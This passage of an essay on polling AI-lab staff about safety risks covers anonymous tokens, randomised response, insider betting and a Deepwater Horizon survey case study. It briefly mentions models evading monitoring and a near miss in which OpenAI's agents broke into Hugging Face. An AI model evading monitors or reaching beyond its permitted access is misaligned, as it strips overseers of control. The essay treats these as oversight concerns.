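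Here the slip is a one-time token, a random number that the employee chooses. In a toy version, the lab publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Everyone divides each result by 33 and keeps only the remainder.

1. The employee chooses the token 5 and a "blinding" number, 2, and works out 5 × 2³ = 40. The remainder is 7.
2. The employee logs in by name and sends this 7 to the lab. The lab checks that the person works there and hasn't already had a token for this poll. It then signs by raising 7 to its secret power: 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28.
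3. The employee divides 28 by the blinding number 2 and gets 14. This is the lab's signature on the token 5, although the lab has seen neither 5 nor 14.
4. Some days later, the employee sends the pollster an answer along with 5 and 14, but no name. The pollster calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine. The pollster accepts the answer if nobody has used this token before.

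Even if the lab and the pollster compared their records, they couldn't connect the 7 to the 5, because another employee's token with a different blinding number could also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the lab's secret from what it publishes.

This would have prevented both errors in *We Will Not Be Divided* if the lab had cooperated. If one person requests a token at 9:00 and an answer arrives at 9:10, the timing reveals who answered, so the lab should issue all tokens in one week and the pollster should open the poll the next. A dishonest lab could sign each employee's token with a different secret number and recognise the tokens later. To prevent this, the pollster should publish a single set of checking numbers for everybody. The lab could also create tokens for people who don't exist, so somebody independent should compare the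 number of tokens with the number of staff. Cryptography can't stop an employee from giving a token to a friend.

### How totals can expose people

Published results can reveal one person's answer even when nobody has a list of names. For example, five people on a team of eight might say they doubt a safeguard. If one person leaves before the next poll and the count falls to four, the team knows that the person who left doubted the safeguard, provided nobody else has changed their mind.

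Organisers usually protect anonymity by setting a minimum group size, such as ten, and withholding results for smaller groups. This doesn't always work. If the organiser publishes results for a department of 40 and for a team of 32 inside it, anyone can subtract one from the other to get the result for the remaining eight people. If someone leaves a group of 30 and the number of yes answers falls from 18 to 17, readers could infer that the person who left had said yes, although this is less certain than in a small group because it is more likely that someone else changed their mind. And if all twelve members of a team say yes, the published result reveals how each of them answered. An organiser should therefore also round the figures, avoid overlapping groups and withhold unanimous results.

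Anonymous signatures raise the same issue. *Pacing the Frontier* lists anonymous signers at start-ups such as Imbue and humans&, where far fewer people could be the signer than at OpenAI, which has thousands of employees.

A minimum group size also hides the teams whose answers a regulator would most like to see. Only a handful of people may run a lab's monitoring, and they know its weaknesses best. A pollster could combine their answers with those of people who do similar work at other labs. The total would not identify the lab with weak monitoring, but it could show that at least one of the labs has the problem.

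### Randomised response

Some employees won't trust the pollster either. Randomised response lets them answer without that trust. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was the person's own answer or the result of the second toss.

Suppose 200 employees answer "Do you think our monitoring would miss a model that tried to evade it?" in this way, and 70 of them, or 35%, say yes. About 100 people will have got tails on the first toss, and about 50 of them will have said yes because of the second. The other 20 "yes" answers came from the 100 or so people who told the truth, which suggests that the true share is 20%:

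0.35 = ½ × 0.20 + ¼

The cost is precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is much larger than for direct answers:

- Direct answers: √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or about 3 percentage points
- Randomised response: 2 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.067, or about 7 percentage points

With randomised response, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 33%. A rise in the estimate from 20% to 30% by the next quarter could easily be due to chance. A lab would need about 1,140 respondents to match the precision of 200 direct answers.

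#### How much protection the coin gives

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person, can be used to measure the protection. An employee whose honest answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for an employee whose honest answer is no. A recorded "yes" is therefore three times as likely from an employee whose honest answer is yes. The privacy parameter is the natural logarithm of this ratio, ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A parameter of zero would mean that the record reveals nothing, and higher values mean weaker protection.

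A manager who initially puts the chance that a certain employee doubts the monitoring at 20%, and then sees that person's recorded "yes", should raise it to 43%:

0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43

That is far from proof, but repeated polls weaken the protection. If the employee tosses new coins each quarter and the record shows "yes" four times in a row, the ratio becomes 3⁴ = 81 and the manager's estimate rises to about 95%. One remedy is for each person's device to store the first randomised answer and resend it until their opinion changes. Another is to combine the coins with one-time tokens, so that nobody can link a person's answers from one quarter to the next.

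People also have to follow the instructions. An employee who trusts the monitoring may not want to say otherwise just because a coin landed on heads. If one in five of the people who are supposed to say yes because of the coin answer no instead, the observed share of yes answers falls from 35% to 30%, and the estimate of the true share falls from 20% to 10%.

If staff trust the pollster, the pollster can achieve the same privacy parameter with much less loss of accuracy by collecting honest answers and adding a small random number to the total before publishing it. For a parameter of 1.1, this would typically shift the total by about 1.3 people. In a poll of 200, that raises the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.9 percentage points. In a team of seven, it would shift the result by about 18 points, so small groups remain a problem. For most questions, tokens and a little noise in the total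 seem a better choice than coins. Coins make more sense when a question is so sensitive that staff would not answer it honestly even to a trusted outsider.

### Campaigners and loyalists

Even if each respondent is a real employee who answers only once, a small group can still distort the result by organising. Campaigners who want a slowdown might all give the alarming answer, or people who want to protect the company might all give the reassuring one. The pollster cannot tell from the answers whether such a group is exaggerating on purpose or is sincere and just keener to reply than everyone else.

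A poll that anyone at the lab may answer is the most vulnerable to an organised group. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 40 are campaigners who all say yes, and 20% of the other 960 would honestly say yes. The true share, counting the campaigners, is about 23%. If all 40 campaigners answer but only 160 of the others do, and 32 of those say yes, the published result is (40 + 32) / 200 = 36%. If the group were instead 40 loyalists who all say no, the result would be 32 / 200 = 16%.

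Randomised response makes this worse, because the pollster's correction assumes that everyone follows the coin toss. A campaigner who ignores it and always says yes counts as one and a half people in the estimate, and a loyalist who always says no counts as minus half a person. The 40 campaigners would raise the estimate to 46%.

Random invitations are the best defence. If the pollster invites 200 of the 1,000 staff at random, only about eight will be campaigners. Even if all eight reply and just 40% of the others do, the result is about 28%, much closer to the truth than 36%. The pollster could also watch for a burst of identical answers within an hour, but a manager reminding the team to take part could also cause one.

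People have more reason to coordinate their answers when a lot depends on the result. AIWI tells respondents that they can neither help nor hurt their employer, because it doesn't rank companies. A lab that ties its poll to a decision can't say this. If the board has agreed to repeat an oversight test whenever more than 30% of staff expect it to fail, 40 campaigners could force an unnecessary test, or 40 loyalists could prevent a necessary one, which is the more dangerous mistake. A board worried about this could set the trigger somewhat lower and accept a few unnecessary tests.

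## Lab employees, public betting sites and leaked information

Campaigners might distort a staff poll to influence a decision. Employees who bet on public sites usually do so to make money, but their bets can also reveal what a lab knows. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest sites, offer the same kind of contract as an internal prediction market, and many of their questions are about AI companies. In one week of December 2025, bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information.

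### The cases so far

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In the preceding week, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and four of them together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The account owners may have worked at OpenAI, but they may also have heard a rumour or guessed correctly.

OpenAI later fired an employee who it found had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to a press report relayed by Gizmodo, a financial data company had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets, which are accounts that don't have to show a name. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora.

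Flags like these are weak evidence. If 1,000 people each bet on five questions with even odds, about 31 will get all five right by luck. In November 2026 the New York Times raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate races, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) found that the trader's broader history suggested other explanations.

The best-documented case involves a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, although the secret concerned internet searches, not AI. The law firm MoFo's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* summarizes the allegations in the complaints. On 15 October 2025, Spagnuolo opened the confidential data for "Year in Search", Google's annual list of top trending searches, and the next day he started betting under the name AlphaRaccoon. On 27 November he checked the data again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken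 Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person. About three hours later he bet on d4vd at odds close to zero. Google published the list on 4 December, and the account made about $1.2 million on stakes of $2.75 million.

Onlookers would have learned much more from Spagnuolo's bet on d4vd, which contradicted what almost everyone believed, than from the bet that Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, would not come first. Spagnuolo staked $937,688 against Censori at an average implied probability of about 85%, according to Fortune (2026). That was presumably the probability of winning, since the same stake at 15% would have made over $5 million. At 85%, the bet would have earned about $165,000 and could have raised an already high price only slightly.

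Users of Discord and X guessed that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google before the government investigated. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, stresses in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that these are only allegations. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, filed a civil case seeking repayment, fines and a permanent trading ban. Google cooperated with the investigation and put the engineer on leave. It said he had used a tool "available to all employees", according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Many thousands of colleagues could therefore have placed the same bets.

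The betting sites themselves also look for insiders. Kalshi noticed that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, and the employer fired the editor (Pollard, 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor*). In June 2026 Kalshi announced that it would ask for employment details before some bets (Washenko, 2026, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*), but an insider can still ask a friend to trade.

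### What the law and company rules forbid

Knowing more than other traders is not illegal in these markets. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers people who trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty they already had, such as an employee's duty to keep the employer's secrets. An outsider who works out a release date from public clues has no such duty.

Prosecutors have to apply older laws to these new markets, and Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two difficulties. First, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has independent economic value to the business. A lab's release date probably does, but an engineer's doubts about the monitoring might not. Second, a commodities fraud charge avoids this problem but requires the contract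 to be a "swap", which roughly means that the event must have economic consequences. Sidley thinks this may be hard to argue for a contract on a list of popular searches.

A court may soon consider the swap question in a different case. A US soldier is due to stand trial in New York, accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

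Employers can act without waiting for the courts, but many have been slow to do so. Semafor contacted more than 100 firms in early 2026 and found that few had explicit rules (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception, forbidding staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* contrasts this with the policy of the gun maker Smith & Wesson, which bars employees from taking any prediction-market position connected to the company.

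A complete ban on bets about the employer seems better for a lab than OpenAI's rule, under which an employee has to decide whether a hunch about a release date comes from public news or from something overheard at work, and investigators then have to prove which it was. The public would also lose little from a ban, provided the lab's policy explicitly allows staff to take part in an authorised poll or internal market.

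### What a price reveals without any names

Suppose a lab publishes the daily price from its internal market on "Will our new model pass the capability threshold for automated research by 31 March?" The price rises from 20% on Monday 11 January to 80% on Wednesday, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold increase. If the traders reason well, they have learned something that is 16 times as likely if the model is going to pass as it would be if the model were going to fail. They have probably learned of a successful training run or a strong result on an internal test.

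A rival can now infer that the lab's current approach works, and roughly when the lab found out. It might spend more on a similar approach or shorten its own safety testing to catch up. An investor can buy shares in the lab's owner or its chip supplier. A hostile state learns that the model is worth stealing, possibly before the lab has added the stronger security that the threshold requires. None of them needs to know who traded. The price doesn't reveal how the lab trained the model. A well-connected rival might have heard rumours anyway, but rumours are much less precise about the size and date of the change.

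Governments have reason to watch such prices. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. Other traders copied these bets, according to Gillison's *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (2026). The collective points out that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, intelligence agencies can too.

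A question can leak information even if nobody sees the answers. Anyone who reads "Will we finish investigating the theft of model weights by Friday?" learns that the lab suspects a theft. Google kept some of its objectives out of its internal market for this reason. A lab can reduce the problem by asking the same questions every time, including questions about theft when it has no reason to suspect one. Staff could report other dangers in an open-ended answer, which the organiser would keep confidential.

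The pattern of trading also reveals information. If a market on sabotage normally has two trades a week and suddenly has 60, something has probably happened, even if buyers and sellers balance and the price stays at 10%. On Polymarket, outsiders can follow a wallet from one bet to the next, which makes an account like AlphaRaccoon's easier to recognise. A lab that publishes a market price should therefore leave out the number of trades and their exact times. A poll with a fixed closing date avoids most of these leaks, and the lab can then protect individual respondents by reporting only on large enough groups and rounding the results.

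### Hiding the secret without losing the warning

The simplest remedy is to publish later, but labs move so fast that even a short delay can use up the whole warning. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely 42 days before the company published its report on the model. Suppose staff notice a dangerous ability on the first of those days, and that this day is equally likely to fall anywhere between two polls:

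| How often staff answer | Delay before publication | Average time until the public knows | Average warning before the lab's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | None | 4 days | 38 days |
| Monthly | None | 15 days | 27 days |
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 29 days | 13 days |
| Quarterly | None | 46 days | None |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 76 days | None |

A quarterly poll would therefore often come too late for this purpose, even without a delay. It could still detect slower changes, such as declining confidence in the monitoring. Staff may also notice some abilities during training, well before the whole company uses a model.

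A lab that delays publishing its results should use the same delay every time. If it publishes reassuring results after a week and alarming ones after a month, outsiders will soon learn that a longer wait means alarming results.

A lab could also publish results in broad bands, such as 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and 75–100%. Rivals would still learn about the most sensitive changes, such as a sudden breakthrough, because a jump from 20% to 80% would move the result from the lowest band to the highest. The public would lose warning time, because a rise from 2% to 24% would stay within the lowest band. The broad answer options in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey hide early signs in much the same way.

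Combined figures for the whole industry work better. If five labs all start at 20% and one jumps to 80%, the average rises from 20% to 32%. Outsiders can see the rise but not which lab caused it. Each of the other labs can subtract its own answer to find that the remaining four now average 35%, and gossip might help it guess which one changed. The slowest lab can also delay publication, so the organiser should set a deadline, leave out any lab that misses it, and state how many took part.

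The remaining option is to give the full results to a confidential recipient, such as the lab's board or a government agency, on the day the poll closes. That recipient gets the warning without delay, but everyone else has to trust it to act, and confidential recipients can also leak the results or trade on them. If the charges against the soldier are true, he placed a bet despite being trusted with military secrets.

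A sensible arrangement would be a monthly poll, with exact results sent to the board immediately and an industry total published two weeks later. Questions about a specific weakness should probably stay with the confidential recipient until the lab has fixed it, since publishing them could help attackers more than it helps the public.

### Share prices and more insiders

A staff forecast could affect the share prices of listed companies such as Meta, Microsoft or Google's parent, Alphabet, as well as contracts linked to the value of unlisted labs. One such contract, linked to Anthropic's value before its stock-market listing, fell by 3.7% when a US order forced the company to suspend two models in June 2026, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*. A poll result would usually be less dramatic than a government order, but a jump from 15% to 60%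 on a question about a dangerous capability might also move the price.

Anyone who sees such a result early can profit from this inside information, including any managers who see it a week ahead to prepare a response. The lab should bar everyone who has seen the results from trading its shares until publication, and should publish when the stock market is closed so that all investors see the results at the same time.

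An internal market also turns many employees into insiders. Before the market opens, perhaps 20 people know that a test went well. Once the price reaches 80%, everybody at the company can see that something went well, and any of them could buy shares or bet on Polymarket. Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* (2026) notes that companies generally wrote their policies for securities, so many would not clearly cover the Polymarket bet. A poll whose results stay hidden until publication does not have this effect.

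For shares, at least, an established solution is the preset plan, in which an employee fixes the schedule of sales in advance and so can't rush to sell after a bad test result. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic was considering in July 2026 whether to make all its employees sell stock through such plans after it goes public. Employees would still want a high share price on the scheduled dates, so the plans would not remove the motive to give reassuring answers in a published poll.

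### Insider trading as a warning system

Some people see leaks through betting sites as a benefit. An online post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, argues that prediction markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside labs by drawing out insiders' private information. It suggests subsidising the most important markets. It also concedes that dangerous information could leak, and that people may change their behaviour in undesirable ways if they expect leaks.

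A public betting site has advantages over a staff poll because it doesn't need the lab's cooperation and a manager can't close it. It also rewards the few people who know something, whose answers might barely change a poll average.

So far, the known and suspected bets by tech employees have been about release dates and search rankings, not failed safeguards, and they gave little notice. Anyone who understood the d4vd bet would have known the result a week before Google announced it, and the suspicious GPT-5.2 bets came at most about a week before the release. Insiders may prefer to bet on events that are close and nearly certain, because their money isn't tied up for long. A regulator would want to hear about a weak safeguard months ahead, while the outcome is still in doubt.

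Prices are also hard for outsiders to interpret. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A reader could not tell whether that figure reflected trades by Anthropic employees, by people who had read the news, or by someone deliberately distorting the price. With a staff poll, the reader at least knows that the respondents are employees.

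Even if the prices were informative, the employee would be profiting from secrets they promised to keep. A defender could reply that whistleblowers also break confidentiality for the public good, but a whistleblower can give a regulator the evidence, while a trader only moves a price and keeps any profit.

Insider trading is also unfair to the people on the other side of the bet. If the allegations are true, most of AlphaRaccoon's $1.2 million came from traders who could not have known what Google's data showed. Traders who expect to lose to insiders may stop betting, which would leave less money to attract the next insider. A sponsor could solve this by funding an automated market maker and bearing the loss itself, roughly as the subsidy proposal implies, but it would then be paying employees to break their contracts.

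The most serious objection to using these markets as an early warning is that traders can profit by withholding what they know. Suppose an engineer discovers that the monitoring will fail its next test, while a contract that pays $1 if it fails sells for 20 cents. Each contract bought at that price will earn a profit of 80 cents. If the engineer tells colleagues first and the price rises to 80 cents, each contract will earn only 20 cents. The engineer therefore has a reason to say nothing until they have finished buying. With small stakes this might take minutes, but AlphaRaccoon's bets were spread over about seven weeks. Afterwards the engineer wants the news to come out, but by then the lab could have deployed the model.

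Outsiders may as well watch the prices on public betting sites, since they exist anyway. But it would be a mistake for a regulator to rely on them, or for a lab to tolerate insider trading in the hope of getting an early warning.

### Betting on an event you can cause or hide

Some traders can affect the outcome of their own bets. According to *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026), Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a US Senate candidate, for trading on contracts tied to his own campaign. Since March 2026, Polymarket has prohibited bets by anyone who can influence the outcome.

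A lab employee who had bet on a serious incident could try to cause one by leaving a test environment connected to the internet or giving a model permissions it shouldn't have. Few people would do this for money, but a lab has thousands of employees and one might be enough. The market would then have contributed to the event it was meant to warn about, which is worse than a distorted forecast.

Hiding an incident is easier, since someone who has bet against it may only need to delay recording it for a few days. In mid-June 2026, traders on Kalshi gave a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access to its suspended models before 1 July. Access returned on 1 July, one day too late, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Nothing suggests that anybody chose the date to win a bet, but a similar delay in entering an incident in a lab's log would look like ordinary slowness.

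Play money removes most of the financial motive, though some motive remains if the lab gives prizes or publishes rankings. People with no stake may not bother to trade. A leaked price would also be just as useful to a rival as one from a real-money market, because the rival only cares whether it is accurate.

Capping stakes gives limited protection, because a small bet on an unlikely incident can pay a lot. If an incident has a market price of 5%, $50 buys 1,000 contracts, which pay $1,000 if it happens. The motive to cause an incident is therefore greatest for the rare events that matter most. A lab that uses real money should cap winnings instead. However, this would also limit how much an honest employee could earn by warning of a rare event, which is part of the market's main advantage.

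An unpaid poll gives nobody a direct profit from an incident. Respondents may still want to be proved right, particularly if the lab ranks them by Brier score. They could also bet on a public site, so the lab would still need its ban on outside betting. An unpaid poll without individual rankings is the safest choice for questions about sabotage, theft and other serious incidents. Play-money markets are better suited to questions about deadlines and routine test scores, because an employee who tries to influence those results will usually do so by working harder.

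## The safety survey on the Deepwater Horizon rig

Staff on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were surveyed from 12 to 16 March 2010. The survey was confidential and unpaid, and a lab might use the same kind for its most serious risks. Many workers told the surveyors that they feared reprisals, but the overall verdict on the rig was favourable. Five weeks later, on 20 April, oil and gas burst out of the well, and the explosion killed 11 people and injured 17.

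### Who took part

Transocean owned the rig and leased it to BP. After four fatal accidents across its fleet in 2009, Transocean hired the risk-management firm Lloyd's Register to review safety culture in its North American division. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned this review in November 2009 and a separate inspection of the rig's equipment in March 2010.

The reviewers surveyed or interviewed hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the disaster. The rigs were the Deepwater Horizon, the Development Driller II, the Marianas and the Discoverer Clear Leader.

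Lloyd's Register treated its reports as confidential, and press accounts quote the workers without naming them. The interviews still protected the workers less than an anonymous form would have. Confidentiality also kept the answers from the public until the New York Times reported on the survey in July.

### What the workers said

The review called the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Crews trusted one another and praised their supervisors, and almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes these findings, along with the qualification that workers thought the rig's managers would act on problems they could fix themselves, but felt they had little influence at divisional or corporate level.

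Published accounts give different figures for how many people feared reprisals. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) reports the result for everyone who took the survey, while the press also gave one for the Deepwater Horizon alone:

| Account | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Coast Guard | All participants | Working in fear of reprisal if an incident or near miss occurred | 43.6% |
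| *Changing Business as Usual* | Crew members | That some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations | 46% |
| Energy Voice | Workers on the four rigs | Fear of reprisals for reporting problems | 43% |
| Energy Voice | Workers on the Deepwater Horizon | The same | 54% |

Some of the differences may come from wording, since being afraid is not the same as thinking that colleagues are afraid. The 54% figure is the least certain of these, because Energy Voice took it from the New York Times' account of leaked documents.

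Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns, but about half feared reprisals. Workers may have trusted their supervisor but expected the company to look for a culprit after an accident. Nearly 40% of participants believed Transocean used its investigations to apportion blame. Some may also have answered favourably because they were afraid to criticise their managers. A lab should therefore ask separately about raising a concern with a manager, reporting an incident and speaking to someone outside the lab.

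About 15% of workers said there were not always enough people to work safely, and some found the safety manual hard to navigate. Crew members also accused managers of putting off maintenance to save money. One said, "Unless it's a sink that needs fixing it isn't getting fixed," according to CBS News' *Oil Rig Co. Had Issues at 3 More Wells*. The equipment inspection supported the complaints about maintenance. It found at least 36 items on the Deepwater Horizon in poor repair, and some of the problems involved the blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

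### What the crew could not see

The most worrying finding was that crews probably believed they were aware of every danger when they were not. The reviewers wrote that crews "don't always know what they don't know." At the trial over the disaster, Transocean's side argued that this referred to inexperienced workers rather than core staff (Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf*).

The Deepwater Horizon's crew felt good about safety on the rig, but they judged it by how seldom injuries kept people off work. Company executives did the same, and had flown to the rig partly to praise its record of zero lost-time incidents (Insurance Journal, 2012). Such a record is some evidence of how well a rig prevents falls and crushed fingers, but very little evidence of whether a well is under control.

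Workers also told the reviewers that Transocean's process for planning tasks and assessing their risks was sound. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found that the company had not planned or managed risk properly at this well. A poll at an AI lab could be misleading in the same way if staff judged the monitoring by how rarely it raised an alarm.

### Whether there was time to act

Transocean received the results, but the summary for its North American division is dated 2 July, 73 days after the blowout. Managers may have heard some of the findings earlier. If they had received everything on 26 March, when the review ended, they would have had 25 days to act before the blowout.

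That was enough time to repair some equipment or to pause the work. BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig, so a two-day pause would have cost it about $1.1 million, less than 1% of the $142 million it had already spent on the well. Every Transocean employee had the authority to stop an unsafe operation. The U.S. Coast Guard found that nobody on the rig used it before 20 April or reported unsafe conditions to a government agency. It concluded that people who fear reprisals are unlikely to report problems, particularly when a delay is expensive.

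But the survey gave managers no specific reason to pause, because many of the decisions that made the well dangerous came later. In the last nine days before the blowout, BP was still changing its plan for sealing and leaving the well. The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling lists nine decisions that increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time. BP's onshore staff made six of them, and people on the rig made only two. Onshore staff at Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, made the other, perhaps with BP.

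Lloyd's Register had asked Transocean's employees about their own company. Even if they had all answered honestly, they could not have described decisions that BP and Halliburton had not yet made. A survey that also covered BP's engineers, with a short weekly follow-up, would have had a better chance of detecting those decisions.

Transocean had other warnings. On 8 March oil or gas had entered the well unexpectedly, which drillers call a kick. Afterwards BP asked Transocean's rig manager, Paul Johnson, how to make the crew more aware of hazards. Johnson replied that he and the people he had asked on the rig could think of nothing they were not already doing, and suggested bringing in someone from outside the industry. A few months earlier, the crew of another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711 in the North Sea, had been slow to respond to signs of a kick. Mud, oil and gas reached the rig floor,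 but nothing ignited and the blowout preventer sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists Transocean's failure to share the lesson among the problems that preceded the disaster.

Senior managers also knew about the culture. A lawyer at the trial said that some Transocean executives had written in internal memos of the company's "lost safety culture", according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. The company had at least commissioned the review, and it told the court that it was making the recommended improvements. On this evidence, Transocean had warnings but too few people who could use them to make a decision about this well.

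### The rigs that did not explode

The alarming answers were easy to pick out after the disaster. Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* reported both the workers' fears and Transocean's summary that workers viewed the rig's management very positively. Transocean complained that the New York Times had taken the criticisms out of context. Both sides could find support in the survey. If the well had not blown out, the company could have presented the review as proof that its crews trusted their managers.

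A fairer test is to look at other rigs where workers said similar things. If the press figures are right and the four rigs had equal numbers of respondents, the share who feared reprisals on the other three averaged about 39%:

(4 × 43% − 54%) / 3 ≈ 39%

The Deepwater Horizon's 54% was higher, but fear was also common on rigs that did not explode. One of them, the Development Driller II, later helped drill a relief well into the same oil reservoir.

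Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009. It praised the training and communication but found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", as SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports. The agency warned Transocean about this two months before the explosion, according to Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010).

Eight rigs showed signs of fear or blame, and one of them had a disaster. One in eight is far too high an estimate of the risk, because the Deepwater Horizon's explosion is the reason most people have heard of these results. Transocean had 139 rigs worldwide, and nobody has published comparable survey answers from all of them.

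Suppose a regulator surveys 1,000 rigs, 10 of which will have a blowout within a year. High levels of fear show up on 80% of those 10 and on 40% of the others:

- Rigs with high fear that will have a blowout: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Rigs with high fear that will not: 0.4 × 990 = 396
- Chance of a blowout on a rig with high fear: 8 / 404 ≈ 2%

The survey is useful because it doubles the estimated risk of a blowout on a flagged rig from 1% to 2%, but 98% of its alarms are false. It would be reasonable to inspect all 404 flagged rigs, but not to shut them down. The survey would also miss two of the ten blowouts, so rigs with reassuring answers should still have ordinary inspections.

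False alarms can be tolerable if following up on them takes little effort. At Transocean, managers could check and repair the 36 faulty items on the inspectors' list, but they couldn't tell what to fix from the percentage of workers who were frightened. The plaintiffs at the trial also pointed to six "riser unloading" events in 2009, in which fluids escaped up the pipe that connects a rig to its well. Such events are much more closely related to a blowout than an unfavourable survey answer is, but a company only learns of them if somebody reports them.

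### Does safety climate predict accidents?

Researchers have tested the same idea in many other workplaces. They use questionnaires to measure safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how seriously their organisation takes safety, and compare the results with accident records. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of what makes work safe. Of the factors examined, a group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

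That does not establish that the safety climate came before the accidents. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of their employer's safety record, so a survey taken after an accident may partly measure the accident's effect. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel surveyed BP's refinery workers and found that the company had not established a trusting and open environment. The distrust may well have existed before the explosion, but a survey done afterwards can't show how much of it did.

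Meta-analyses that separated studies measuring safety climate before accidents from those measuring it afterwards found that climate had some predictive value. Clarke (2006), in *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance*, found that the link with accidents was consistent only in studies that measured climate first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety climate and injuries*, found that climate predicted later injuries, but that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate somewhat better. The correlations were roughly between −0.2 and −0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that a better climate always goes with fewer injuries. At −0.25, climate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in injuries.

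This evidence is enough to justify surveying workers, but not to forecast an accident at one site. The studies also mostly counted injuries to individual workers, which happen often enough to analyse. The Deepwater Horizon had an excellent injury record when it exploded, so a questionnaire that predicts injuries fairly well could still predict blowouts poorly.

Even after the blowout, a review commissioned by BP concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that the review had not checked whether BP followed its own risk policies at this well.

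### What a lab could learn from the rig

Workers on a rig or at a lab are likely to see shortcuts before anyone else, but they may also be the ones taking them. The Deepwater Horizon's crew routinely bypassed a system that cut the electrical power when it detected gas, because restarting it was a nuisance. They also set gas alarms so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. Someone who takes shortcuts like these every week may stop thinking of them as dangerous and truthfully report feeling safe.

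Staff would answer questions about what they did more accurately than questions about how safe they feel. A lab could ask, "In the past month, has anyone on your team switched off a monitoring check or shortened a safety test to meet a deadline?" If 30% of a team says yes, the board can find out which checks or tests were affected and why. Fear would still distort the answers, so the anonymity methods that suit an outside poll also matter for an internal survey.

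The results also have to reach whoever can stop the work. Transocean, which owned the rig, received the survey results, but BP controlled the plan for the well. A lab could make the same mistake by sending the results of a poll about safeguards to its human resources department when a product executive sets the release date. The people who decide on releases should also answer the poll, since the monitoring team may not know that somebody has moved a deadline.

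Survey answers are much harder to calibrate against accidents at labs than at oil companies. An offshore regulator can compare dozens of rigs that do similar work and draw on decades of accident records. If six labs each had a serious accident once every 20 years, there would be about three in a decade, too few to show which answers had predicted them. Near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, are more common and could supply some of the missing data if labs record them in the same way.

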